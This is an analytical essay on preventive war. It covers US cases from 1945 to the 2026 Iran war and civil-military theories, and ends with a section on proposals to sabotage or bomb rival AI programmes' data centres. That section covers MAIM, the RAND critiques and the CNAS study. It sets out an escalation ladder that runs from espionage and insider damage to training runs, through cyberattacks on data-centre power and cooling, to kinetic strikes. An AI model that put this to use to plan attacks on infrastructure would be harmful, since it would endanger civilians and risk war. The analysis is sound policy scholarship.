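The weakness of Iraq and Iran explains much of the decision to attack them. Kennedy would not risk even a few Soviet bombs falling on American cities, a danger neither Bush nor Trump faced. But earlier presidents had not attacked simply because an enemy lacked nuclear weapons. China had none in September 1964, when President Johnson decided to let its test go ahead, and in 1994 North Korea deterred Clinton mostly with artillery aimed at Seoul.

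Iran could threaten the Gulf states in a similar way, and by November 2026 it had fired more than 7,000 missiles and drones at them. Trump had less reason than Clinton to take the threat seriously beforehand, because Iran had responded weakly to the 2025 strikes and Netanyahu was telling him it would do so again. Most of the damage would also fall on countries other than the United States. Several Gulf governments were reluctant to help, but the *Washington Post* reported that the Saudi crown prince had privately urged Trump to attack, which Saudi Arabia denied.

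Standing plans made an attack easier to order but not inevitable. American staffs had plans for attacking the Soviet Union, China and Yongbyon that no president used. The Fordow plan was unusually narrow. Officers had spent fifteen years on one target and had a bomb that suited it, so Trump could order the strike at a few days' notice and expect it to be over in a night. By contrast, Rumsfeld had the existing Iraq plan rewritten for more than a year until it matched the war he wanted.

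Israel influenced the decision on Iran more than any plan did. In 1963 the Chinese Nationalists also wanted an attack on China, but they could not carry one out without American aircraft, so Kennedy could leave the idea alone. Israel could start a war with Iran by itself, but it needed American help to destroy the Fordow enrichment plant. In June 2025 Trump was deciding whether to join a war that was already going well, which is easier than starting one. In 2026 he and Netanyahu planned the attack together, and Israeli pressure explains that decision less well because Trump could have withheld American help. Israeli pressure does not explain the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when no ally was already fighting. Bush invaded mainly because of the fear that followed 11 September and intelligence that turned out to be wrong.

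The Pentagon put the military cost of the Iran war at $48.3 billion by November, and the Republicans lost control of Congress that month. The day after the election, Vance wrote that the war was the reason. JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026) reports that Trump agreed with Vance's account but said he would go to war again, because Iran could not be allowed a nuclear weapon. Trump added that he had expected oil to reach $300 a barrel. If that is true, he chose war even though he expected it to be expensive. But he said this after the election, and before the war he had told the public that it would be easily won.

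## Do officers press for preventive war and civilians hold them back?

In 1954 a study group of American officers proposed starting a war with the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower refused. In 2026 President Trump went to war with Iran although General Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had warned him of the risks. Political scientists who study military organisations have good explanations for why the officers of 1954 favoured war, but they find it harder to explain the caution of Caine and many other soldiers.

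### Why officers might want to strike first

Barry Posen argues in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of Britain, France and Germany between the world wars, that armed forces generally prefer offensive plans. An attacker can choose when and where to fight and follow a rehearsed plan, while a defender has to react. Offensive plans also tend to justify larger forces and more independence from civilians. But this preference concerns how to fight, and an army can plan to attack as soon as war begins without wanting to start one, as the American staffs did in the war plans Halfmoon and Trojan.

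In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Scott Sagan and Kenneth Waltz (2003) debate whether more nuclear-armed states would make the world safer. Sagan thinks they would not, partly because he expects officers to favour preventive war more than civilians do. He gives five reasons. People who choose a military career and spend it preparing for war tend to think that war is inevitable in the long run, and so better fought now than later. Their training teaches them to think of victory as defeating the enemy's forces, and to give less weight to diplomatic, moral and domestic drawbacks. They like offensive, decisive operations, which a preventive war would allow. They plan more for the immediate war than for its aftermath. And they regard running the postwar world as the politicians' job.

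In the toy model, attacking is worthwhile when the chance that the rival is dangerous exceeds 42 per cent. An officer who is sure that war is coming has set that chance at 100 per cent. If he also leaves the aftermath to the politicians, he omits part of the cost of war, *c*, from his calculation. Both mistakes favour attack, and an honest and competent officer could easily make them.

Sagan has good American evidence from the early 1950s. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining, the air force chief of staff, warned the other Chiefs of a "coming national crisis" once the Soviet Union could destroy the United States. If the United States had not achieved its aims by then, he wrote, it had to be ready for "such decisions as might involve general war". In November 1954 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the National Security Council that the Chiefs could guarantee a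 good outcome in a nuclear war only if the war came before the Soviet Union had plenty of atomic weapons.

Van Evera (2001), in the draft book chapter *Militarism*, calls armed forces "both unwarlike and war-causing". He rejects the old idea that soldiers want war because they profit from it. He argues instead that they want money and independence, so they tell civilians that enemies are hostile, conquest is easy and moving first brings a great advantage. Civilians may then start a war because of these claims, or officers may come to believe them after years of repetition. He cites a 1971 study which found that since the Second World War the American services had asked every year for 25 to 35 per cent more than the president and Congress thought adequate. In the late 1950s, air force intelligence also believed the Soviet lead in missiles was larger than army or navy intelligence did, and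 the air force had the most to gain from the claim.

Unlike Sagan's account, Van Evera's explains why the services disagreed. All officers share roughly the training that Sagan describes, but most of the American officers who argued for preventive war were airmen, whose service would have carried it out. General Ridgway, who objected strongly in 1954, led the army.

Both theories fit Imperial Germany better than the United States. Silverstone's *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* (2016) describes how General Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, pressed for war with France in 1875. Moltke expected France to be ready by 1877 and estimated that waiting would lead to another 100,000 German deaths. In 1887 he and his deputy, Alfred von Waldersee, wanted to attack Russia that winter. Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor, refused both times. He believed the army would win but thought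 victory would unite the rest of Europe against Germany. After Bismarck's fall in 1890, officers pressed for war again in 1905, 1909, 1912 and 1914, according to Van Evera. Van Evera finds only one other full-blown case of militarism, imperial Japan, and thinks the United States arguably had a mild one in the early Cold War.

### Waltz's objections

Waltz thinks the drawbacks of a preventive attack are plain enough to deter officers and civilians alike. A country that attacked before its rival had any bombs would have to destroy the rival's ability to start again, or else be prepared to repeat the attack or occupy the country. Waltz considers either "forbiddingly difficult", though he allows that attacking at that stage might seem sensible. Once the rival has even a few weapons, he thinks the mere possibility of retaliation should be enough to prevent an attack. He also denies that officers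 are more likely than civilians to recommend force in a crisis, so it should matter little which group has more influence.

Sagan accepts that this last point may be true of force in general. In November 1950, after China had entered the Korean War, Truman's senior military and civilian advisers all recommended against using the atomic bomb in Korea. Sagan claims only that preventive war is different.

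American presidents have never attacked a country that had nuclear weapons, which supports Waltz. His argument about rivals without nuclear weapons has held up less well, because the prospect of having to occupy a country or repeat an attack did not stop presidents from occupying Iraq in 2003 or bombing Iran in 2025 and again in 2026. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) points out that Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. A long run without a nuclear preventive war is therefore weaker evidence for Waltz than it looks.

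### What soldiers and veterans advise

In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), Richard Betts compared military and civilian advice on using force between 1945 and 1972. Van Evera cites him for the finding that American officers were no more hawkish than civilians, and adds that since 1972 officers' advice has, if anything, become more dovish relative to that of civilians. Betts did find that once the country had decided to fight, officers wanted to use force quickly and massively, while civilians were more willing to increase it gradually. He also found that officers had the most influence when they advised against using force.

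Gelpi and Feaver (2002), in *Speak Softly and Carry a Big Stick*, statistically compared the share of veterans in the executive branch and Congress between 1816 and 1992 with the country's record in militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. When more veterans were in government, the United States was less likely to start a dispute but used more force in the disputes it did start. In *Choosing Your Battles*, Feaver and Gelpi also found that leading civilians who had never served were more likely than officers to advocate force.

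Feaver and Gelpi studied veterans partly because their surveys showed that veterans think more like serving officers than like other civilians. They report in *Hagel and the Veteran Effect* (2013) that leading civilians who had never served were five times as likely as rising officers to call humanitarian missions "very important". Officers and leading veterans were much keener on the Powell doctrine, General Colin Powell's view that the country should use force rarely but decisively.

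These results do not refute Sagan. Most militarised disputes are much smaller than a preventive war, and veterans in Congress have a different role from generals advising the president. A large share of veterans also often means that the country recently fought a big war, which might itself make people reluctant to start another. Feaver and Gelpi say the effect remained substantial after they controlled for the usual predictors of conflict, but they call it one cause among many. Their example of officers' reluctance is humanitarian missions, whereas an officer may see a preventive attack as defending the country, a task veterans usually support.

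Iraq is better evidence against Sagan, because that war was preventive. In *Soldier's Voice*, written six months before the invasion, Owens (2002) cites newspaper reports that many senior officers, serving and retired, preferred to keep containing Saddam Hussein. Critics had revived the insult "chicken hawk" for civilians who wanted the war but had avoided military service.

None of this shows that officers give better advice. Feaver and Gelpi write that their analysis cannot settle whether soldiers or civilians are right about how often and how hard the country should fight.

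### The American cases since 1945

The table lists the cases covered so far except Grenada, where removing a future threat was only one of several American aims. It includes Berlin because a civilian, Kaysen, drafted the first-strike plan, although the strike was not preventive.

| Case | Who proposed or favoured force | Who opposed or doubted it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bikini report, 1947 | A board of three civilians and four officers | State and Defense Department officials, who opposed publication | No change in the law |
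| Soviet Union, 1950 | Navy Secretary Matthews; General Anderson | Truman; Nitze's team | Refused |
| Soviet Union, 1953–54 | Advance Study Group; Twining | Eisenhower; Ridgway | Refused |
| Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 | Most of the Joint Chiefs; Dulles | Eisenhower | No attack |
| Berlin, 1961 | Kaysen, if a war over the city went badly | Sorensen; Raskin; Nitze | Never became a plan |
| Cuba, 1962 | Joint Chiefs | Robert Kennedy and Ball, who objected to surprise | Blockade |
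| China, 1963–64 | Kennedy and Bundy explored it; the Chinese Nationalists wanted it | The Chiefs, in April 1963; Robert Johnson | China tested its bomb |
| North Korea, 1994 | Perry, as a last resort | Kim Young-sam | Negotiated freeze |
| Iraq, 2003 | Bush; Cheney; Rumsfeld | Newbold and some other officers | Invasion |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Bush, because the intelligence was weak | Refused; Israel bombed the reactor |
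| North Korea, 2017–18 | McMaster, as one option | Cha | No strike |
| Iran, June 2025 | Netanyahu; Trump | 47 senators, who later voted to limit further attacks | Strike |
| Iran, February 2026 | Netanyahu; Trump | Caine warned of the risks | War |

Officers were the main advocates in only three of the thirteen cases: the Soviet Union in 1953–54, the Taiwan Strait and Cuba. All three date from before 1963, and the secretary of state supported the officers over the Taiwan Strait. Since then the main advocates have usually been civilians or allied governments. McMaster is a partial exception because he was a serving general, though in a post that civilians usually hold.

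Sagan counts China in the 1960s as another example of officers favouring preventive war and civilians doubting it. He is right that the State Department was sceptical and that the Chiefs suggested considering nuclear weapons. But they did so in a plan a civilian had requested, after they had advised against overt force. LeMay signed that advice, so even his support for attack depended on the target.

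The change after 1963 may be partly an illusion. Historians can read the staff papers of the 1950s, but most of the equivalent papers from the past twenty years are still secret, so the public might not learn for decades if officers proposed a preventive war in 2005. Evidence of recent military advice comes from memoirs, testimony and leaks, and an officer who opposed an unpopular war has more reason to talk afterwards than one who supported it.

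The pattern in the decisions is more reliable. In no case in the table did officers talk a president into attacking. Civilian restraint since 1945 has mostly come from presidents. When the president himself came to favour force, as in Iraq and both attacks on Iran, none of his subordinates stopped him.

### What restrained the presidents?

States that are losing ground to a rival usually prefer non-military responses and rarely go to war. *Strategies of Prevention* (Walker 2008) found this pattern in its study of how Britain, Russia and the United States dealt with decline from 1816. The Russian and American cases run until the 1990s. American restraint during the Cold War was therefore not unusual, but people disagree about the reasons for it.

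Silverstone emphasises a moral norm against preventive war. He argues that people came to regard it as aggression after the First World War, and that American leaders agreed after 1945. They also worried that if the United States broke the norm, other countries would do the same and call it self-defence. If the norm restrained presidents, we would expect them to have refused even attacks that looked winnable with fairly few losses. The Taiwan Strait crisis fits this best, since China had no atomic bomb and Eisenhower admitted that holding back was a military disadvantage.

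Sagan thinks Eisenhower clearly had no moral objection to preventive war and rejected it because even a victory would not be worth it. In June 1954 Eisenhower asked officers to imagine the Soviet Union in ruins, without a government or communications. "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" he said. This objection was practical, and his 1953 memorandum to Dulles shows that he had not ruled out preventive war. But he also gave moral reasons in public, and he could easily have held both kinds of objection. Kennedy is a harder case for Silverstone. He wondered aloud about sending an anonymous aircraft to bomb China, so he was worried about being blamed. That is some evidence that a norm against preventive war existed, but not that he believed in it.

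Silverstone thinks Americans became more tolerant of preventive war from the early 1990s. In 1950 Truman's government disowned Matthews at once, but when presidential candidate Hillary Clinton promised in September 2015 to use force if Iran tried to get a nuclear weapon, Silverstone observes that hardly anyone argued about it. The wars in Iraq and Iran fit his timing, but presidents did not attack North Korea in 1994 or 2017, or Syria in 2007, despite the weaker norm. Other countries did not necessarily follow the American example. When Silverstone interviewed 120 graduate students and 18 academics at a Chinese university in 2008, they overwhelmingly rejected the Bush administration's doctrine, though he warns that such a small sample cannot represent official policy.

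If presidents held back because they doubted an attack would work, they should have done so when targets were hidden or easy to rebuild. This explanation fits the Soviet Union in 1950, China and Cuba. It also helps explain why Trump bombed Fordow, since the air force had a bomb built for the purpose. But it does not fit the 2026 war, which he began when nobody could say where Iran's enriched uranium was.

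Fear of retaliation is a better explanation. It explains why Eisenhower in 1954, Kennedy over Cuba and Clinton over North Korea held back, and why the United States attacked Iraq and Iran, neither of which could hit an American city with a nuclear weapon. China couldn't either in 1964, and the United States still held back, but Sagan reports that after Moscow refused to cooperate, American officials feared the Soviets might retaliate on China's behalf.

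Allies are a poor general explanation for American restraint. Western Europe and South Korea were a reason for caution because they would have suffered first in a war, but the Chinese Nationalists and Israel wanted the United States to attack.

A president who is confident that he can deter a rival later should be less likely to attack it now. Eisenhower doubted that war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and hoped that its system would eventually collapse from within. Robert Johnson expected a nuclear China to be cautious. Bush did not trust deterrence to work on Saddam Hussein, and Trump would not accept a nuclear-armed Iran. But a president who has already decided on war has a strong incentive to call the enemy undeterrable, so such statements are weak evidence of his motives. In 1994 Clinton's advisers did not think they could accept a North Korean bomb, yet he did not attack.

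Retaliation and deterrence together explain most of the cases in the table. Presidents attacked when they thought the enemy could not do the United States terrible damage now and could not be safely deterred later. When one of these conditions was missing, they usually chose another policy. The Taiwan Strait fits this rule less well, and Silverstone's norm probably helps explain it. In Syria the deciding factor was weak intelligence. With thirteen cases and five explanations, it is easy to find a pattern after the event, so the rule is a weak guide to what the next president will do.

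### Principals and agents

Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) compares civilians and officers to employers and employees. Civilians are "principals" who decide what they want done, and officers are their "agents", who know more about how to do it and may want something else. He says officers "work" when they do what civilians want, in the way civilians want it, and "shirk" when they pursue their own preferences. An officer can shirk without disobeying an order, for example by leaking a plan, exaggerating the drawbacks of an option he dislikes or working slowly. Civilians then decide how closely to watch him and whether to punish him, but close supervision takes time and expertise they often lack.

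Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer gains 1 from getting his own way and loses 5 if he is punished. He will do as civilians wish if he thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that they will catch and punish him. Civilians can raise that chance by watching more closely, or they can appoint officers who agree with them and so gain less from shirking.

In December 1887, Moltke and Waldersee met the emperor without Bismarck to argue for war, which was shirking in Feaver's sense. Waldersee had also secretly lobbied for war in Vienna. Anderson, who taught preventive war to officers at the Air War College, is a milder example of shirking. No American commander is known to have launched a preventive attack against orders. The more common risk is that officers influence the information and choices that reach the president.

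Feaver also argues that civilians have a right to be wrong, so officers should give honest advice and then carry out the decision, even if they think it foolish. By this standard civilian control worked in 2003 and 2026, when officers followed orders to fight wars that some of them doubted. Civilian control can prevent officers from starting a preventive war, but it can't prevent a president from starting one. In the surveys that Feaver and Gelpi describe, 93 per cent of leading officers said civilian control was absolutely safe and secure, compared with 59 per cent of leading civilians.

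### The means of control and their weaknesses

A president can use a written policy to tell staffs what he will not consider. Eisenhower's ban on preventive war made it harder for officers to send him openly preventive proposals, and Radford acknowledged to the NSC in November 1954 that official policy prohibited such a war. But according to Sagan, the air force kept preventive-war ideas in its doctrine manuals even after Truman had rejected them. A policy can also leave a gap, as NSC 68 did by allowing an attack on warning without explaining what counted as warning. A president can also write a different policy, as Bush did in 2002.

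Dismissal is quicker and more public. After Anderson lost his job, senior officers became very cautious about openly discussing preventive war, but Sagan finds that private support stayed high. He lists General Vandenberg, who suspended Anderson, among those who privately sympathised. Punishing an officer for his public statements does little to change his colleagues' beliefs and may lead them to hide those beliefs. It can also discourage useful warnings. Wolfowitz only contradicted General Shinseki publicly over the size of an occupation force, but that was enough to show other officers that giving an unwelcome estimate could embarrass them.

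Civilians can also read the war plans and ask questions, as Kennedy's staff did in 1961, though General Power left most of their questions unanswered. A reviewer who cannot check the figures has to rely on the people who wrote the plan. Civilian review does not always lead to restraint, since Kaysen's review led him to propose a first strike of his own.

Competing analysis gives a president a second opinion. Sagan's best example is from the mid-1950s, when SAC planned to send its bombers in a crisis to crowded overseas bases, where a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed them. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the air force, pointed out the danger. SAC officers resisted, partly because they feared outside interference, so the analysts took their findings directly to senior air force leaders, who changed the plans. Navy supporters of missile-carrying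 submarines similarly had to seek backing from the Killian Committee, a group of outside experts, because most admirals preferred ordinary ships.

A president who knows that his weapons will survive an attack can wait, so he is under less pressure to attack first. Sagan adds that officers who expect to strike first have little reason to spend money on protecting their forces. Outside analysts corrected that neglect, which made it easier for presidents to hold back.

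A second opinion is useful only if the president wants it. President Johnson heard the State Department's doubts about attacking China, but he was already inclined to wait. In 2002 experts in the State and Energy Departments disputed parts of the nuclear case against Iraq, and Bush invaded anyway. The number of people who advise the president also matters. *Council of War* (Rearden, 2012) explains that Congress made the Joint Chiefs official advisers in 1947 but passed nearly all of their duties to the chairman in 1986. In 1954 Eisenhower heard Ridgway's objection as well as Radford's warnings. A president can now get a clear answer from one officer, and a dissenting chief has less standing to make himself heard.

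The most effective method may be to control which options the staffs draft, because a president usually chooses from those he is given. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Chiefs narrowed Kennedy's options by rejecting a strike on the missiles alone, and McNamara added one by suggesting a blockade. But civilians can also use this power to prepare a war, as Rumsfeld did when he had the Iraq plan rewritten.

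## Who proposes planning strikes on rival AI programmes, and who objects?

Since 2023 a small number of researchers and former officials have suggested that a government might have to attack an AI programme before it succeeds. Some propose threatening sabotage to keep the peace, and others propose studying in advance an attack that would be used only as a last resort. Most of them think the first country to build a sufficiently advanced AI could gain a lasting advantage over the rest. Their critics, several of them at RAND, doubt this or think threatening to attack would make matters worse.

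### What an attacker would aim at

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means AI that performs at human level across a wide range of tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence would be far more capable. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, defines it as a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field.

People worry about a lasting advantage largely because AI might be able to do AI research. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that the first nation with such a system might keep widening its lead in both attack and defence. In the toy model's terms, this would be a large, fast and perhaps permanent shift in power, the kind most likely to provoke a preventive war.

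Developers train the most advanced AI models, called "frontier" models, in data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes training clusters of more than 100,000 chips and expects a single training run to need up to a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a city. Running a finished model for its users takes about half as much power as the training facility uses. Data centres this large are hard to hide, which makes them the obvious target, but destroying them might not stop the programme.

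Three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in 2026, Iran sent drones against Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) calls this the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. Iran was retaliating, not trying to stop anyone from developing AI, but the attack showed that a state was willing to strike data centres.

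### Fear of a rival and fear of losing control

One motive for attacking an AI programme is the usual motive for preventive war, fear of a rival's growing strength. The other is fear that nobody could control a superintelligence, so it might kill everyone regardless of who built it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, addressed the second fear in a March 2023 article for *TIME*. He called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. If a country outside the agreement broke the ban, he wrote, others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He would have accepted some risk of nuclear war to enforce it. But he did not single out China, and the ban would have stopped American companies too.

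The two motives affect bargaining differently. When the danger is a rival's power, one side's gain is the other's loss, and a government that bombs its rival will want to continue its own programme. But if the danger is loss of control, both governments are safer if neither builds the system, which gives them a common reason to agree on limits. A government would have trouble persuading anyone that it bombed a foreign data centre to protect human survival if it was racing ahead with its own programme.

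### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, combined the two fears. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In its central passage, quoted in the reply *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the paper argues that a rival's powerful AI threatens other states' survival whether the rival keeps or loses control of it, and that those states will therefore "act to disable threatening AI projects" instead of waiting.

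Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. Under MAIM, a government would not seek sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of escalating steps. A state would first spy on the rival project to learn how far it had got. It could then covertly damage training runs, for example through an insider. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally destroy the site with a kinetic strike. In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs gave Kennedy's officials a similar list of ways to stop the Chinese bomb.

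Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing how states would behave, not urging them to attack. They think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already exists, but they also recommend ways to keep it stable. Governments should make the escalation ladder clear to each other, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger war. They should improve their cyberweapons so that they have less need to bomb. They should also build data centres far from cities, distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial AI, and allow enough inspection for rivals to tell which is which.

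A government that followed this advice would have to ask its staffs to identify the rival's data centres and prepare options for attacking them. MAIM is therefore a proposal to plan attacks, even though its purpose is deterrence. These would be preventive strikes, because the attacker would be acting on a forecast of what the finished system could do.

China may be more likely than the United States to attack first. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the United States leads in frontier models by a matter of months, so China currently has more reason to fear that a rival will develop more advanced AI first. Delaney and *Superintelligence Strategy* both treat the danger as applying to any country. An American reader who finds it reasonable to plan strikes on Chinese data centres should therefore expect Chinese officers to find it just as reasonable to plan strikes on American ones.

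### When would the threat deter anyone?

Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and two conclusions, which makes it easier to test. One difficulty is that the more a government expects to gain from reaching superintelligence first, the higher the chance of successful sabotage must be to deter it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gains 10 if it gets there first, loses 5 if a rival sabotages the attempt, and gets nothing if it holds back. It will race unless the chance of successful sabotage is above about 67 per cent. If winning is worth 100 instead, that chance has to be above about 95 per cent.

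Nuclear deterrence can work even if retaliation is much less certain than sabotage would need to be, because retaliation would be so destructive. In the toy model, any chance of retaliation above one in five was enough to deter an attack. A government whose AI project is sabotaged loses only the project, and can perhaps start again. So the more valuable superintelligence appears to be, the more reliable sabotage has to be to deter a government from pursuing it. People who believe that the winner would dominate the world have the strongest motive to threaten an attack, but also the most reason to doubt that the threat would work.

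A government could make up for this by threatening something worse than sabotage, such as a wider war, but the most damaging threats are also the least credible. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and no American president has ever attacked a nuclear-armed country. A threat of covert sabotage is easier to believe because the attacker can deny the sabotage and the victim may choose not to respond.

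### RAND's objections

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, three RAND researchers, replied to *Superintelligence Strategy* the same month in a commentary called *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. They objected to the paper's comparison of MAIM with mutual assured destruction, because under MAIM a state threatens to attack before its rival finishes a project, rather than to retaliate after an attack. They also doubted that sabotage would be as easy as the paper assumed.

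Their first objection is the more serious, and it does not depend on the details of any technology. 

A president with a secure nuclear force can wait, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) waiting is dangerous, because the rival may finish its project in the meantime. Uncertainty about the rival's progress therefore pushes both governments to act early, although it should make them cautious.

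A defender of MAIM can answer that states will be tempted to sabotage each other with or without a written theory, and that agreed rules are safer than improvisation. This is a fair reply for espionage and cyberattacks, but a weaker one for bombing, which governments do not do out of habit. Announcing the threat also gives a rival a reason to hide or fortify its data centres, and MAIM is stable only if they stay exposed.

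Mazarr has also argued for mutual restraint, in which both governments would stop seeking decisive superiority in AI. This would remove the motive for attack instead of balancing one threat against another. But it faces the commitment problem, because each side would worry that the other was secretly continuing. The Kennedy administration could use photographs to confirm that Soviet missiles were leaving Cuba, but photographs of a data centre don't show what its chips are computing. Restraint would be easier to sustain if both governments mainly feared losing control of the technology, because a government that cheated would also be endangering itself.

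Frelinger and Mueller (2026) offer another alternative in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so that the country can survive the arrival of AGI whoever builds it first. They do not aim to win the race or slow it down. They draw on the changes that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and seem to have in mind changes like the dispersal of SAC's vulnerable bombers, which RAND's analysts urged in the 1950s.

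Rideout and MAIM give nearly opposite advice about data centres. Under MAIM, each side's projects must remain vulnerable for the threat of sabotage to be credible, whereas Frelinger and Mueller want the American ones to be hard to disable. In the toy model, their strategy maintains *q*, the declining state's chance in a later war. If the United States could cope with a Chinese AGI, it would have little reason to bomb one. The strategy would fail if superintelligence were as overwhelming as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear, because no amount of resilience would then be enough.

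Much of the dispute therefore depends on how large the first mover's advantage would be. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found the same division in exercises they ran on how the US government should respond to AGI. Participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Nobody can measure this advantage yet, so a president would be choosing between forecasts. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection whose contributors include Mueller and Fearon, predicts that the race between the two countries will intensify, which would make that choice more pressing.

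### Planning in fiction and in the war colleges

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a fictional account of how superintelligence might arrive. In it, China steals an American model but remains behind, and American officials draw up contingency plans that include kinetic strikes on Chinese data centres. *AI 2027* is presented as a forecast, not as advice. It shows that well-informed people found such planning plausible, but it is not evidence that any had taken place.

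In a talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, warned that the temptation of "preemptive war" might grow as governments realised that AGI could bring a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. The war he described would be preventive, not preemptive. He said there were already "whispers in war colleges and military journals", and shouts from Silicon Valley. The remark recalls General Anderson's lectures at the Air War College, but it is one man's impression, and informal talk among officers is far short of a military option presented to a president.

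### What the CNAS study recommends

The most controversial proposal came on 27 August 2026 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines how AGI might affect competition between the United States and China. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama White House.

Stokes does not predict that AGI will arrive. He assumes a world in which it exists or is imminent, and divides the competition into four phases:

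| Phase | Position of the two countries |
|---|---|
| 1 | Both are pursuing AGI |
| 2 | One is on the verge of it |
| 3 | One has it and the other does not |
| 4 | Both have it |

The temptation to attack is probably greatest in the second phase, when one country still has a chance to stop the other. But Stokes warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. A president might then believe that China was about to develop AGI when it was still years away or had already done so.

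He is also more cautious than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about how valuable AGI would be. A country would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. That weakens the case for a preventive strike, since the attacker would risk a war to prevent an advantage that might never appear.

Stokes makes nine recommendations. One is to hold an exercise on the circumstances in which Washington might act against a Chinese AGI programme, and how, though none of the nine is to bomb Chinese data centres. Another is to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. He also recommends better ways to track progress towards AGI, and talks on the subject with China and American allies.

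However, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he writes that a state could sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattacks, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls kinetic attacks "the final option" and says they would be the most dangerous and carry the greatest risk of escalation. At an online event on 3 September, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. This goes further than an exercise, because deciding what evidence would justify an attack is an early step in preparing one.

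Stokes has also argued for diplomacy. In a May article about the coming summit in Beijing, Stokes and Remler (2026) urged Trump to talk to China about military AI. They argued that successful talks would reduce the risk of war with China, and that China would get the blame if it walked out. A CNAS (2025) commentary from the previous December placed military preemption at one extreme of the AGI debate and called for humility, because nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

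### How the study became a call for bombing

Many people learned of the study from headlines that left out most of this. TechRadar's headline said that a former Obama official had said to bomb Chinese data centres. The article also claimed that Stokes thought AGI was inevitable, a question he had expressly declined to judge. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the strikes as a recommendation that had attracted wide criticism. The entry is labelled as AI-written, and the OECD warns that the entry does not represent its official views.

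Chinese coverage was angrier. The military section of china.com ran the headline *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), roughly "'Utterly reckless': US think tank actually proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres". The state-run Global Times called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said China would not let the "fantasy" succeed. It warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country could label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat.

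Global Times unfairly treated Stokes's phrase about working backwards from the science to policy as an admission that he wanted to influence the government. He was comparing AGI with nuclear weapons, which officials had to understand before they could make policy about them. Global Times had better grounds for worrying that such ideas might reach the government, since people regularly move between Washington's think tanks and government posts. Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later coordinated Asia policy at the White House.

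William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, made the most direct objection. He said that hitting data centres because of how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between two nuclear powers. TechRadar asked whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres for its own protection. Anderson's 1950 argument had the same flaw, since it could also have justified a Soviet strike on the United States.

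In 1954, the planning board of Eisenhower's National Security Council worried that communist leaders might attack first if they decided the United States was bent on war. The reaction to the CNAS study shows how easily leaders could reach that conclusion over AI. Within about a week of Stokes proposing an exercise, Chinese readers were being told that influential Americans wanted to bomb them.

### What the two governments have said

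American planners would first have to decide whether China is trying to build AGI at all. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy. Stokes finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but that Chinese developers as a whole are less devoted to it than Silicon Valley is. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, openly say they are pursuing it. A strike meant to stop a Chinese national drive for AGI could therefore hit a programme with other aims, much as the invasion of Iraq was partly meant to stop a nuclear programme that had ended in 1991.

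The proposals for planning strikes come from researchers, writers and former officials, and none of them documents an official plan in either country. Such a plan could still exist, because military staffs keep their options secret. The Bikini report, which proposed striking first, did not become public for 28 years.

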